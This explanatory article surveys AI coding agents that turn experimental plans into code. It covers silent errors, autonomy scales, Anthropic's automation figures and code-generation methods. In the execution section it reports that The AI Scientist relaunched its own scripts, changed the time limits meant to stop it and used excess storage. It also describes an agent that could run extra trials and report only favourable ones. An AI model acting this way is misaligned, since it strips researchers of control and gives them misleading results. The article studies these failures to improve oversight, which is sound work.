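# Automated code generation for running AI-designed experiments: levels of autonomy and problems of reliability

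## What happens between an experimental plan and a reported result

Automated code generation for experiments is the use of AI systems to turn a research plan into a program, run it and report the results. These systems usually rely on a *coding agent*, a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next. The model works through a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, files, memory and limits. The harness executes the model's commands, returns the printed output and kills any process that exceeds its time limit. Most of these experiments are computational, typically comparisons between machine-learning methods, because a single program can contain the entire study. In chemistry or biology, the agent's code may instead control laboratory instruments.

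A researcher who gives an agent an experimental plan gets back a number, a table or a whole manuscript. To produce it, the agent makes many small choices that the plan did not settle, and the reported result depends on them.

### A toy experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a data augmentation makes an image classifier more accurate. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, here mirrored photographs, so that the classifier learns from more variety. The plan names three datasets of labelled images. On each dataset, the agent trains the classifier with the mirrored copies in one *arm* of the experiment and without them in the other. The arm without them is the *baseline*, to which the researcher compares the new method.

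Training starts from random settings and shuffles the examples, so a single comparison could come out either way by luck. The plan therefore repeats each arm with five *seeds*, numbers that fix the random choices so they can be repeated. A *run* is one execution of the code with one configuration and one seed, so three datasets, two arms and five seeds make 30 runs. For each dataset, the result is the mean accuracy of the five augmented runs minus the mean accuracy of the five baseline runs. Suppose the differences are 2.4, 1.3 and −0.1 percentage points, and the agent reports an average gain of 1.2 points.

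In the seventeenth run, the machine runs out of memory and the program stops with an error message. This is a *loud failure*, one that is obvious from a crash or a missing output file. The agent reads the message, processes fewer images at a time, and continues.

Suppose instead that the classifier learns more slowly with the mirrored copies, so the agent doubles the training time for that arm and leaves the baseline alone. All 30 runs finish and the accuracies look reasonable, but the gain of 1.2 points may come entirely from the extra training. This is a *silent error*, a mistake in code or procedure that lets the run finish and produce a plausible but wrong result. The agent had a sensible reason for the change, and no error message prompts anyone to check it.

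### The chain from intent to claim

Dividing the work into stages helps locate where such an error enters. In *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science*, Twist, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish six stages: intent, experimental design, implementation, execution, evidence and claim. The study changes form between stages, from a question to a procedure, a program, a set of runs and eventually a sentence in a paper. Each change brings what they call an assurance obligation, meaning that the assumptions, constraints and records that mattered in the old form must survive into the new one. Checking each stage separately does not meet this obligation, because a program can perfectly implement the wrong design. Twist and colleagues also give one documented failure for each stage. They chose these six cases as illustrations, so the cases show that such failures happen but not how often.

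*Intent* is the question together with its assumptions. The toy question assumes that a mirrored picture still shows the same thing, which is true of cats but not of handwritten letters, where a mirrored "b" is a "d". If one of the three datasets contains letters, the experiment gives the classifier false labels. The researcher may know this but never write it down. A system can also miss the question itself. Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses, produced scientifically plausible ones that did not always address the question it had received.

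The *experimental design* turns the question into datasets, arms, a metric, seeds and a rule for when to stop. A *plan specification* records these choices in a form that a person or program can check the code against. It can still leave details undefined. "Accuracy", for example, could mean accuracy on all the test images or on some of them, and the choice can change the number by more than the effect under study. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that matched a published accuracy of about 0.89 almost perfectly, but on a different subset of the data from the one used in the original study, so comparing the two numbers would not have revealed the mismatch.

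That case comes from AutoMat, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce 85 claims from materials science papers. The best of five settings succeeded on 53% of them. The models date from early 2026 and better ones have since come out, so that rate is probably out of date. Agents most often failed by leaving the procedure incomplete or departing from the prescribed method. They evidently lose much of a plan when they turn it from prose into a program. When they had to rebuild the procedure from the paper's text alone, success fell to nearly zero in every setting except the best, whereas it ranged from 37% to 71% when they had the original code, models or data.

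The next stage is *implementation*, in which the agent writes the code. If the agent writes a switch for the augmentation but misspells its name in one file, the program ignores the switch, both arms train identically, and any gain in the table is noise. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI across the research process, lists among the field's basic weaknesses that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. Twist and colleagues cite an example from EXP-Bench, a benchmark built on published experiments, in which agents kept a study's broad scientific goal but put invalid operations into its code.

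During *execution*, the program runs on a machine with limited memory and time. Suppose the plan calls for 30 runs. If two crash and the agent drops them, or replaces their seeds with more favorable ones, the results table no longer reports the planned experiment. An agent can also change the limits themselves. The developers of The AI Scientist, an automated research system from 2024, reported that it relaunched its own scripts, changed the time limits that should have stopped it, and used excessive storage. Twist and colleagues conclude that the limits have to be outside the agent's control.

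Running the experiment produces files, and *evidence* is what someone extracts from them. Each of the 30 log files might list an accuracy after every pass through the data. Taking the last value from the baseline logs and the highest from the augmented logs would show a gain even if augmentation had no effect. Dilan-Pantojas and colleagues, whom Twist and colleagues cite for this stage, found substantial errors when AI systems read quantities off scientific figures. Once a wrong value is in a table, the software that processes it next treats it like any other value.

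Readers often cannot tell whether the published code produced the reported result, because the records of the runs are missing. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or *execution traces* (the recorded commands, configurations and outputs of the runs).

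The *claim* is the sentence that the evidence is supposed to support. In the toy example, "Mirroring improves accuracy by 1.2 points" gives a fair average but describes the results poorly, because accuracy did not change on one dataset. Eulig found a worse kind of error in a particle-physics study cited by Twist and colleagues, in which agents offered explanations that their own numerical results contradicted. Agents also had trouble with interpretation in AutoMat, where success rates were only 36% to 45% on tasks that mainly required analysing existing outputs and judging whether they supported the claim.

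Mistakes near the start of the chain do the most damage because every later stage builds on them. Kong and colleagues make the general point that later steps can amplify early errors. In the toy experiment, the mirrored letters would distort the reported result even if all 30 runs finished without errors and the average was computed and summarized correctly.

### Why an experiment is harder to check than a program

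What is missing here is what software engineers call an *oracle*, an independent way to tell whether an output is right. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the testing literature, gives the example of a function that decides whether a given year is a leap year. The tester can compare its output with known answers. For most real programs, nobody knows the answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. This is the *oracle problem*, and an experiment is an extreme case of it, because the researcher is doing the 30 runs to find out what mirroring does to accuracy.

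Much of the reputation of coding agents comes from a task that does not have this difficulty. In SWE-bench, the standard benchmark for software repair, an agent receives a code repository with a reported fault and writes a fix, and hidden tests then check whether the fix works. Ding and colleagues attribute the strength of this setup to three properties of the tests.

People wrote the tests before the agent began, the tests return pass or fail, and the agent cannot rewrite them to make them easier. For the toy experiment, nobody can write a test that requires a gain of 1.2 points, because the experiment is run to find out what the gain is. Someone could write tests that check that all 30 output files exist and that every accuracy lies between 0 and 100%, but the version with the doubled training time passes both.

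Coding benchmarks also fix the environment. A SWE-bench task specifies the exact state of the repository, the versions of all the supporting software and the command to run. An experimental result has no such fixed setup. Ding and colleagues point out that an accuracy of 0.91 is correct only for a particular data split, seed, preprocessing and metric definition. In the toy experiment, the agent settles much of this while writing the code, so two agents could follow the same plan and report different gains even though both programs work.

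Finally, the tests are designed to reject fixes that look right but are wrong. The toy experiment has no such check. A gain caused by unequal training time looks the same as one caused by mirroring, and a researcher hoping for a gain has little reason to question it.

Ding and colleagues make this comparison for the *reproduction* of published results, where the original paper gives a reference number, which a new experiment lacks. Even when there is such a number, matching it does not show that the procedure was right. In the AutoMat case, the number matched even though the procedure did not. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), an account of building cosmology software with AI under a physicist's supervision, gives a clearer example. At one stage the code included an arbitrary correction factor of 0.27. The code passed every comparison with the reference values, across nine spectra and hundreds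 of points, with errors below 1%. The tests could not expose the factor because it had been fitted to the same cosmological settings that they used, but tests with different settings could have.

Testers have partial substitutes for an oracle, some of which compare two related runs instead of checking one run against a known answer. For instance, if the agent sets the augmentation to change nothing, the augmented arm's result should be very close to the baseline's for the same seed. With the doubled training time it probably would not be, and the researcher would discover the error without knowing the true effect of mirroring.

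### From robot scientists to coding agents

Most earlier attempts to automate research had built-in checks. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, begins with DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements, and credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with first letting an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. King's own group then built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and carried out experiments to distinguish between them, and revised its beliefs. By King's account, it was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Its successor Eve, which King and colleagues described in 2015, screened compounds for new drugs. These robots logged their hypotheses and the origin of their data in machine-readable form, and kept or rejected each hypothesis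 based on physical measurements. Automated model search, which developed in the 2010s, ran entirely on computers. Programs such as Auto-WEKA tried out combinations of learning algorithms and settings. They could not reinterpret the experiment because, as Ding and colleagues note, they worked within a narrow space of options and towards a goal that a machine could score.

The AI Scientist (2024) did not have those restrictions. A language model proposed the idea, wrote and ran the code, and drafted the paper, for roughly $15 per paper. This greatly widened the range of possible experiments, but the check on the result was now the opinion of an automated reviewer, also a language model. *Nature* published the developers' account of the work in March 2026.

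By late 2026 coding agents were doing a large share of the research at the companies that make them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and ran none of it with full autonomy. The grading behind these figures deserves some caution, because Claude investigated how the company carries out each task and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR, a nonprofit outside evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice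 as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. Readers cannot fully retrace METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Code review has not sped up to match code generation. Human review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Chen and Stratton found the same bottleneck in ordinary software production, using records from 718 firms (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026). After firms adopted coding agents, programmers produced more code, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

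## Levels of autonomy in running experiments

An *autonomy level* describes how much of the work a system does and decides without a person. Anyone who sets up an experiment with a coding agent chooses a level, often without naming it, by placing *approval gates*, the points at which the system must wait for a person's decision. Several published scales number these levels. The scales measure different things, even though most of them end at 5, so the same experiment can be level 3 on one scale and level 4 on another.

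### Five axes and six levels

To build a scale for their survey of 24 automated research systems, Ding and colleagues first split autonomy into five axes. *Initiative* concerns who selects the problem and the next action. In the toy experiment with the mirrored photographs, the researcher chose the problem. *Judgment* concerns who decides whether an idea is new, whether a result is valid and whether the evidence is sufficient, for example whether five seeds are enough to claim a gain. *Execution* concerns whether the system can start the 30 runs without asking permission for each step. *Iteration* concerns what happens after the results come in. When mirroring fails on one of the three datasets, a system that iterates would revise its hypothesis, perhaps to "mirroring helps except on letters". *Accountability* concerns whether the developers disclose the prompts, seeds, execution traces and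 human interventions.

From these axes they derive six levels:

- L0, assistive: the model helps a person who does the work.
- L1, tool-augmented: the model can search and write code, but a person drives.
- L2, stage-local: the system completes one bounded stage by itself, such as reviewing a manuscript.
- L3, pipeline: the system chains several stages together, at the fullest from idea to report.
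- L4, closed-loop: the results of one step determine the next step.
- L5, open-ended: an aspiration, at which Ding and colleagues place no system.

A single number cannot show where a system falls on all five axes. Ding and colleagues separate judgment from execution because a system at L2 or L3 can automate research tasks while a person still makes the scientific judgments. Accountability is even less related to the level, since a system can reach L4 even if its developers have released nothing that an outsider could inspect.

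### What chooses the next experiment

L4 covers two kinds of loop. Suppose the agent finishes the 30 runs, then tries rotated photographs and then cropped ones, each time keeping the version with the highest accuracy. Ding and colleagues call this a mechanical loop (L4-m) because an internal metric determines what happens next. In a validated loop (L4-v), an oracle outside the system, such as a physical measurement or an independent checker, determines whether a result changes the hypothesis.

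Silent errors are more likely to persist in a mechanical loop than in one with an independent checker. If the agent doubles the training time in one round and accuracy rises, a mechanical loop keeps the change and builds the next round on it. Over many rounds, such a loop selects for mistakes that inflate accuracy, because it keeps any change that raises the score. An independent checker that reran both arms with equal training time would probably find that the gain disappeared.

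Nine of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues gathered up to June 2026 reach L4. Seven of the nine, including The AI Scientist and its successor, run mechanical loops. Claw AI Lab's developers claim a closed loop, but the material they released does not show how results feed back into the next step. The only validated loop is in CAMEO, a materials-science platform from 2020 that uses a physical measurement to select the next experiment. CAMEO predates agents built on language models, so no language-model system in the sample has a validated loop.

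Two newer systems came close. MASTER, also from materials science, optimizes a computed success score, and a human expert reads the results only after the run ends, so its loop counts as mechanical. ChatBattery ends with a real laboratory synthesis, but Ding and colleagues put it at L3 because the synthesis confirms the final candidate and does not steer the search. That is consistent with their rule, but it means that a higher level does not imply a better-tested result. The AI Scientist is one level higher than ChatBattery, yet it relied on an automated reviewer, while ChatBattery's final candidate was physically tested.

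### How far to trust the labels

Of the 24 systems, 21 involve a person at least once, usually at the start. Ding and colleagues list ten representative systems in detail. In six of them, a person supplies a topic, a template or a baseline and has no listed role after that. Only two of the ten, CAMEO and the chemistry agent ChemCrow, also have a person approve individual steps.

CAMEO is at L4 even though a person approves each step, while Proactive Reviewer, a paper-reviewing agent, is at L2 even though it has no point at which a person can intervene. The level evidently reflects how much of the research cycle a system covers more than how often a person can stop it. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the levels that CAMEO runs unattended or that Proactive Reviewer is supervised.

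The labels are also hard to reproduce. A second coder graded ten of the systems, chosen at random, without seeing the first coder's grades, and the two agreed on the autonomy level for only five. For nine of the ten, they agreed on which artifacts the developers had released. Some of the disagreement may come from a difference in reading material rather than from the scale, because the second coder read only abstracts while the first had read the full papers. With a sample of ten, five matches are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the coders differed by one level or three.

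The figure looks a little worse after accounting for chance agreement, because at least 17 of the 24 systems are at L3 or L4, and two people guessing between those levels would agree fairly often. Ding and colleagues treat the levels as coarse labels. A gap between L1 and L4 is probably meaningful, but a one-level gap may only reflect who did the grading, and another coder could easily have put seven or eleven systems at L4 instead of nine. To judge a particular system, it is safer to check its code and harness settings for the facts behind the grade, such as what signal selects the next run and which actions need a person's approval.

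### Other scales, other quantities

A single grade for a whole system also hides differences between tasks. In *ZGCM-1*, Jiyan He and colleagues (2026) describe building a language model of about 7 billion parameters with agents involved throughout, and they grade each kind of task separately. At their L1, people direct and carry out the work while AI assists with single steps. At L2, AI executes workflows that people specify, and people handle the exceptions. At L3, AI adapts and manages routine workflows but needs approval for consequential decisions. At L4, AI plans, executes and iterates by itself within objectives that people set, and at L5 it also chooses the objectives.

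In *ZGCM-1*, nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task, and the team then agreed on a level for each. The consensus was L4 for experimentation and monitoring and for deployment engineering, L2 for the design of the model's architecture and for the design of its learning algorithms, and L3 for the other seven. No contributor rated either design task above L3, and only one of the 99 individual ratings was L5. The contributors were rating a workflow they had built and used themselves, and the paper presents the ratings as judgments, not standardized measurements.

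Agents at L4 on this scale could launch experiments, diagnose failures from the logs and adjust training settings or computing resources without human intervention. This freedom helps when a run exceeds the machine's memory, but it also allowed the agent in the toy experiment to double the training time of one arm. Both repairs would receive the same grade because the scale measures autonomy, not the quality of the output.

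*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how much of each task AI does on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient. At 2 it "assists" by speeding up parts of the task, but a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 3 it "collaborates", doing large parts under close direction while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5 it is autonomous, with little or no human involvement. Anthropic uses this scale for its own research and writes the levels as AL0 to AL5.

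Epoch AI's wording does not require a feedback loop. An agent that writes most of a summary memo from a one-line request is at 4 on its scale, whereas Ding and colleagues reserve 4 for systems whose results determine the next step. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and invites corrections.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by what remains for the user to do. From level 1 to level 5, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant (whom the agent asks for advice), an approver (who decides only on consequential matters) and an observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still be designed to work at level 1.

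An August 2026 survey of molecular agents defines autonomy by which loops a system closes without mandatory human approval. This definition is practical because anyone with access to the harness can check where approval is required. However, it does not count a person who watches closely and can intervene but is not required to.

### One experiment on five scales

Three ways of running the toy experiment show how much the numbers differ. In the first, the researcher tells the agent what code to write for each step, reads the code and starts every run. In the second, the agent receives the plan, writes the code, launches the 30 runs, fixes crashes and fills in the results table. It must ask before departing from the plan, and the researcher approves the finished table. In the third, the researcher asks only which augmentation gives the best accuracy. The agent designs the runs, uses the accuracies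 from each round to choose the next augmentation and stops when accuracy no longer improves. The researcher can watch the logs.

| How the experiment runs | Ding and colleagues | Epoch AI, as used by Anthropic | *ZGCM-1* | Role of the user | Loops closed without a mandatory gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher directs each step and starts each run | L1 | AL2, assists | L1 | Level 1, operator | None |
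| Agent carries out the plan, researcher approves changes and results | L3 | AL4, leads | L3 | Level 4, approver | Running and repairing the code |
| Agent chooses each new round by accuracy | L4-m | AL5, autonomous | L4 | Level 5, observer | Repairing the code, and choosing the next experiment |

All the scales rank the three setups in the same order, so much of the disagreement is about where one level ends and the next begins. But "level 4" describes the second setup on two of the scales and the third setup on two others. In the second, a person sees every departure from the plan that the agent reports and approves the final table. In the third, nobody has to see anything before the agent acts on it. If a developer advertises a level 4 system without naming the scale, users can't tell how much human review it requires.

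Some of these grades are debatable. The second setup gets L3 because it chains coding, execution and analysis, and Ding and colleagues place a data-analysis agent covering the same three stages at that level. A stricter grader might require the full path from idea to report for L3 and call the setup L2. The third setup stays at L4 in the ZGCM-1 column because the researcher chose the objective. That choice does not affect the grade on Epoch AI's scale, so the same run can count as fully autonomous there.

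### The figures from inside Anthropic

Epoch AI's scale matters most in practice because Anthropic uses it to measure the share of work that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. IT之家 reports that, to build the index behind this figure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail.

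*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) also quotes the company's report as saying that more than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above. Since none of it was fully autonomous, subtracting the 26% leaves about two thirds at exactly "collaborates", where a person still makes the decisions.

"Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. This definition doesn't specify how closely the person checks the work, and dedicated human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of the agents' activity. Pistillo and colleagues think it plausible that people no longer make the granular decisions on such tasks. In an experiment, these decisions include how long to train each arm, which test images to count and what to do about a seed whose run crashes, and any of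 them can change the result.

The share of tasks that AI leads across a whole company can hide a closed loop, meaning a line of research in which AI leads everything from choosing the experiment to reading the results. For example, a laboratory might have four lines of research with 25 tasks in each, and AI might lead 25 of the 100 tasks. The laboratory would report 25% whether those tasks were spread evenly, so that people made decisions in every line, or made up one entire line. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to publish a level for each category of task and to flag any closed loop.

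Anthropic's figures currently have few points of comparison. OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed at the tasks in Epoch AI's list, but not the tasks' automation levels. It also reports 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in its research organization as of November 2026. That ratio measures the volume of effort, so it includes time an agent spends repeating a failed experiment.

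Faster research is not evidence of high autonomy either. According to a summary by Globaia, METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and most of that came from AI helping researchers. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers there described "signs of life". This fits the automation figures, in which most of the work is still collaborative.

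### Separate levels for design and execution

In the ZGCM-1 project, agents ran the experiments, while the design of architectures and algorithms depended more on people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the opposite arrangement. The model under test designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, and a separate coding agent writes and runs the code. Every participant uses the same coding agent, so a model cannot score well just by being a better programmer. The test measures what Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental research taste, and they use it to compare AI systems with human experts.

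Pistillo and colleagues observe that AI agents are getting better at research judgement, citing *TasteVal* among several sources. If so, the L2 for design work in ZGCM-1 may describe one team's workflow in 2026 rather than a lasting limit on what AI can do.

*TasteVal* does not fit on a single scale of autonomy. On the axes of Ding and colleagues, the model under test handles judgment and iteration, the coding agent handles execution, and the people who wrote the tasks keep part of the initiative. An overall level would hide this division of labor, which makes the setup informative. Errors can also arise between design and execution. If the model under test specifies a fair comparison but the coding agent implements an unfair one, the model will base its conclusions on the agent's flawed result.

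Some companies already let AI agents design experiments in real projects, not only in tests. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people contributed little beyond the overall direction. They distinguish *direction-setting*, which is deciding which questions and experiments to pursue, from *authorization*, which is approving decisions with severe or hard-to-reverse effects, such as an expensive training run or the release of a model. At the companies they examined, authorization still rests with people. Epoch AI's task list includes research decisions, such as which experiment to run next, but not safety-critical ones, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents, so a company's automation figures could change without showing who makes the safety-critical decisions.

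Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring an agent's permissions alongside its level, starting with how much computing it can use for experiments at its own discretion. In the second setup in the table, for example, one researcher might cap the agent at the 30 planned runs, while another might let it start as many as it likes as long as the final results table has 30 entries. Both versions get the same grades on all five scales. But the second agent could do 300 runs and report only the 30 most favorable, and the researcher who approves the results table couldn't tell from the table alone.

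## Turning a plan into experiment code

A cap of 30 runs keeps an agent from doing 300 and reporting the best, but the plan must also specify what happens inside each run. Researchers tend to plan in prose, and a paragraph that a colleague would find clear can still be implemented as several programs that give different results.

### Writing the plan specification

For the toy experiment, the researcher might write: "Find out whether adding mirrored copies of the training photographs improves accuracy on these three datasets. Hold out 20% of the images for testing, train for 50 epochs and use five seeds." An *epoch* is one pass through all the training images. An agent can start on this right away, but it will have to decide at least two things the researcher didn't specify.

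One is whether to mirror before or after holding out the test images. Suppose each dataset has 12,500 photographs. If the agent sets 2,500 aside and mirrors only the other 10,000, no test picture has its mirror image in the training data. If it mirrors all 12,500 and then splits the resulting 25,000 pictures at random, about 80% of the test pictures have their mirror image in the training data. This is *data leakage*, in which information from the test data reaches the method under test and inflates its score. The baseline arm has no mirrored pictures, so only the augmented arm benefits.

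The other is what "50 epochs" means. In the baseline arm, the classifier trains on 10,000 photographs in batches of 100 and is updated after each batch, which makes 100 updates per epoch and 5,000 in all. The augmented arm has 20,000 pictures, so 50 epochs make 10,000 updates. Its training time is again twice the baseline's, this time without anyone having decided on it. The agent could equally well have mirrored each photograph with a probability of one half as the program loads it, a common technique that keeps the arm at 5,000 updates.

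The specification below closes both gaps. A short program can carry out every check in the last column without knowing whether mirroring helps.

| Part | What the specification fixes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Data splits | Name and version of each dataset; a stored list of 10,000 training and 2,500 test image numbers, drawn up before any mirroring | No image number is in both lists |
| Arms | Baseline: the training images. Augmented: the same images plus one mirrored copy of each. All other settings equal | The two configuration files differ in one line |
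| Metric | Percentage of all 2,500 test images that the classifier gets right after its last update | Each run has 2,500 predictions |
| Seeds | 1 to 5 in both arms; a crashed run restarts with the same seed | Each arm has seeds 1 to 5 once per dataset |
| Stopping rule | Each run ends after 5,000 updates, and the experiment ends after 30 runs | Every log shows 5,000 updates |
| Required outputs | For each run: configuration, seed, log and the prediction for every test image | 30 complete folders exist |

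With 5,000 updates, the augmented classifier is trained on each original photograph half as often, so a researcher could prefer equal epochs. Either stopping rule is defensible if the researcher chooses it and the report states it. A dataset of handwritten letters would pass all six checks despite its false labels, because those labels come from a mistaken assumption in the question. Most research systems come without the records required in the last row, according to a count by Ding and colleagues.

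Published papers have the same kinds of gaps. *SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the descriptions of 100 algorithms in language-processing papers with the original code and found four kinds of missing detail: settings such as the batch size, safeguards against numerical problems such as division by zero, conventions such as how to split the data, and practical techniques such as stopping training early. When the team added the missing details to the prompt, the share of correct programs from DeepSeek-V3 rose from 22% to 47%, but two smaller models gained only four or five percentage points.

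An agent's fluent summary of a plan is weak evidence that it has the right values for the experiment's settings, and a researcher learns more by asking for the values themselves. In AutoMat, the materials-science benchmark, Huang and colleagues also tested a model that could read the paper and files but could not run anything. It scored 4.88 out of 5 for understanding the claims, but on 28 of the 85 claims it understood the claim well and still got the method and settings wrong or incomplete.

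Agents often fill gaps in a specification by analogy. One AutoMat agent needed data files for bromine, caesium and lead. The bromine file was version 1.4, so the agent assumed that the other two were as well, searched for files that did not exist and declared the task impossible. That error was obvious, but a wrong guess about epochs would still have produced a results table, and the error could have gone unnoticed. It therefore helps to end a specification by asking the agent to list, before the first run, every choice it had to make itself.

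### Ways of generating the code

Developers have found several ways to turn a plan into a program. They differ mainly in how much working code the agent starts with.

The AI Scientist (2024) edits a working template. People first write a small program that trains a baseline model, evaluates it and plots the results. The agent receives this program and an idea, plans a series of experiments and changes the program for each one. The template supplies code for loading data and measuring accuracy, but the agent can only study what the template makes possible. Its developers warned that it could implement ideas wrongly or compare them unfairly with baselines. Both mistakes are easy to make in a template, because an edit meant for either the new method or the baseline can change code they share, or change a setting for only one of them.

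*FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark for machine-learning research agents, restricts this kind of editing. Its prompt gives the agent starter files, a fixed list of commands, the results of the original code and a list of files it must not change. If a change would affect a protected file, the agent has to find another way, such as a separate wrapper or a new configuration option. In the toy experiment, the researcher would protect the lists of test images and the accuracy function. This prevents the agent from changing how success is measured, but it could still train one arm longer than the other because the training script has to stay editable.

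The AI Scientist-v2 (2025) uses tree search and needs no template. The agent writes and runs several candidate scripts, then branches from each one, trying to repair those that crashed and writing improved versions of those that worked. The work proceeds in four stages: a first working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove single components. Between stages, a language model picks the most promising script as the starting point for the next one. One bad early decision does not ruin the project, because other branches remain.

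Tree search has the same weakness as mechanical loops, because it too keeps whatever raises the score. Suppose mirroring has no effect, and the measured gain varies by chance between scripts with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The best of 20 independent scripts will then show an average gain of about 0.9 points. Rerunning that script with new seeds would expose a lucky result, but not one caused by test images leaking into training, since the leak recurs with every seed.

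Search can also drift from the idea it was supposed to test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, examined the records of three AI Scientist-v2 runs and found a component that the plan described as an addition to an existing model but that the code implemented as a replacement for it. The score therefore measured the effect of a different change from the one planned.

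More elaborate search does not necessarily find better code either. *FML-bench* (2026) compared research agents on 18 tasks. The AI Scientist-v2 came first with a mean normalized improvement of 0.193, but Autoresearch, which uses a simple greedy strategy, reached 0.192. The original AI Scientist was near the bottom. These figures measure improvement over a baseline, so they do not show whether the winning code matched its description.

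CodeScientist (2025) gives the agent a library of tested code blocks, short programs for common actions such as sending a prompt to a language model or testing whether a difference is statistically significant. The agent receives the plan with the relevant blocks and combines them into an experiment. This spares it from writing its own statistical code, where errors are hard to notice. Errors tend to occur instead where the agent connects the blocks. For example, a correct significance test gives a wrong answer if the agent runs it on 2,500 separate test images when the plan called for five seeds. CodeScientist produced 19 candidate discoveries, and its developers judged six of them at least minimally sound and new after outside review, code review and attempts at replication.

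PaperCoder turns machine-learning papers into code repositories without any starting code. As Kong and colleagues describe it, separate agents handle planning, analysis and writing. The planning stage decides which files the repository needs and how they depend on each other, the analysis stage works out what each file must do, and the system then writes the files in order. This keeps a large program coherent, but the typical error is also consistent across files. If the plan gets "50 epochs" wrong, the configuration, training script and documentation will all contain the same mistake, so a reviewer won't find it by looking for contradictions between them.

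When a paper omits a detail, PaperCoder has to guess it. *AutoReproduce* (2025) describes a system that looks for missing details in related papers and their code. One agent picks the most relevant papers, three by default, summarizes them and finds their repositories, and another agent extracts the relevant code. This works well for details that a whole field handles the same way, such as the usual split of a well-known dataset, but less well when the new study deliberately departs from standard practice.

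The most tightly controlled procedure is an ordered blueprint, which Wang and colleagues built into their harness, Xcientist. A planner breaks the program into steps, each with a goal, a list of input files, the folders the agent may write to, and a command that tests the result. A worker agent carries out the step, and a separate validator checks the output against the step's requirements and returns failures for repair. The scheduler also scans the finished code for references to files outside the project folder, because nobody could rebuild the experiment on another machine without those files. The last step is a *smoke test*, a trial of the whole program to see whether it works at all. It has to use the real data and model, so an agent cannot pass it with placeholder data.

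The blueprint also requires a switch for every component of the proposed method, which disables or replaces that component without changing anything else. In a traffic-forecasting study, Wang and colleagues used such a test on a filter that was supposed to remove redundant information. Removing the filter changed the average error by only 0.0019, out of a total of about 1.6, and they replaced the filter. A switch is only useful if someone runs the comparison. In another of their studies, on memory for language-model agents, the complete system improved but some component tests were missing, so it is unclear which parts caused the improvement.

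Checking code against a blueprint reveals only the departures from the plan that the blueprint's requirements cover. In the traffic study, the first candidate was supposed to add corrections to an existing forecasting model but replaced the model instead, the same mistake as in the AI Scientist-v2 run. Later versions restored the model.

Wang and colleagues audited three studies and matched 114 of Xcientist's 122 claims about its implementations to the code that had run, compared with 12 of 43 for The AI Scientist-v2. Most of that gap reflects missing records, since the auditors found a definite mismatch in only one Xcientist claim and two from The AI Scientist-v2. The auditors also built one of the systems, and the claims differed between systems. The audit is therefore good evidence that blueprints leave code that people can check, but much weaker evidence that they make the code more faithful.

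AutoMat tests more directly whether imposed structure helps. Huang and colleagues built an agent that planned with read-only access, then prepared the software, ran the steps in a fixed order and analysed the results in a separate session. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same model in both. Neither did clearly better. The structured agent drew fewer overconfident conclusions (in 9 runs rather than 17, out of 85) but had more technical breakdowns (34 rather than 25), perhaps because a fixed order leaves less room for improvised repairs. The structured agent had no component switches, so the result does not fully apply to Xcientist.

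### How often the code follows the method

Whatever the procedure, the program can run without implementing the plan correctly. *SA-Bench* (2026) uses the term *semantic drift* for code that executes but departs from the paper's specification, for instance because of one misread formula. Such a mistake produces no error message, unlike a syntax error, which usually stops the program.

Four benchmarks from 2025 measure how well agents turn a stated method into code. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on complete experiments, and a benchmark by Xiang and colleagues tests them on single algorithms. Kong and colleagues summarize the other two, ResearchCodeBench and OpenAI's PaperBench.

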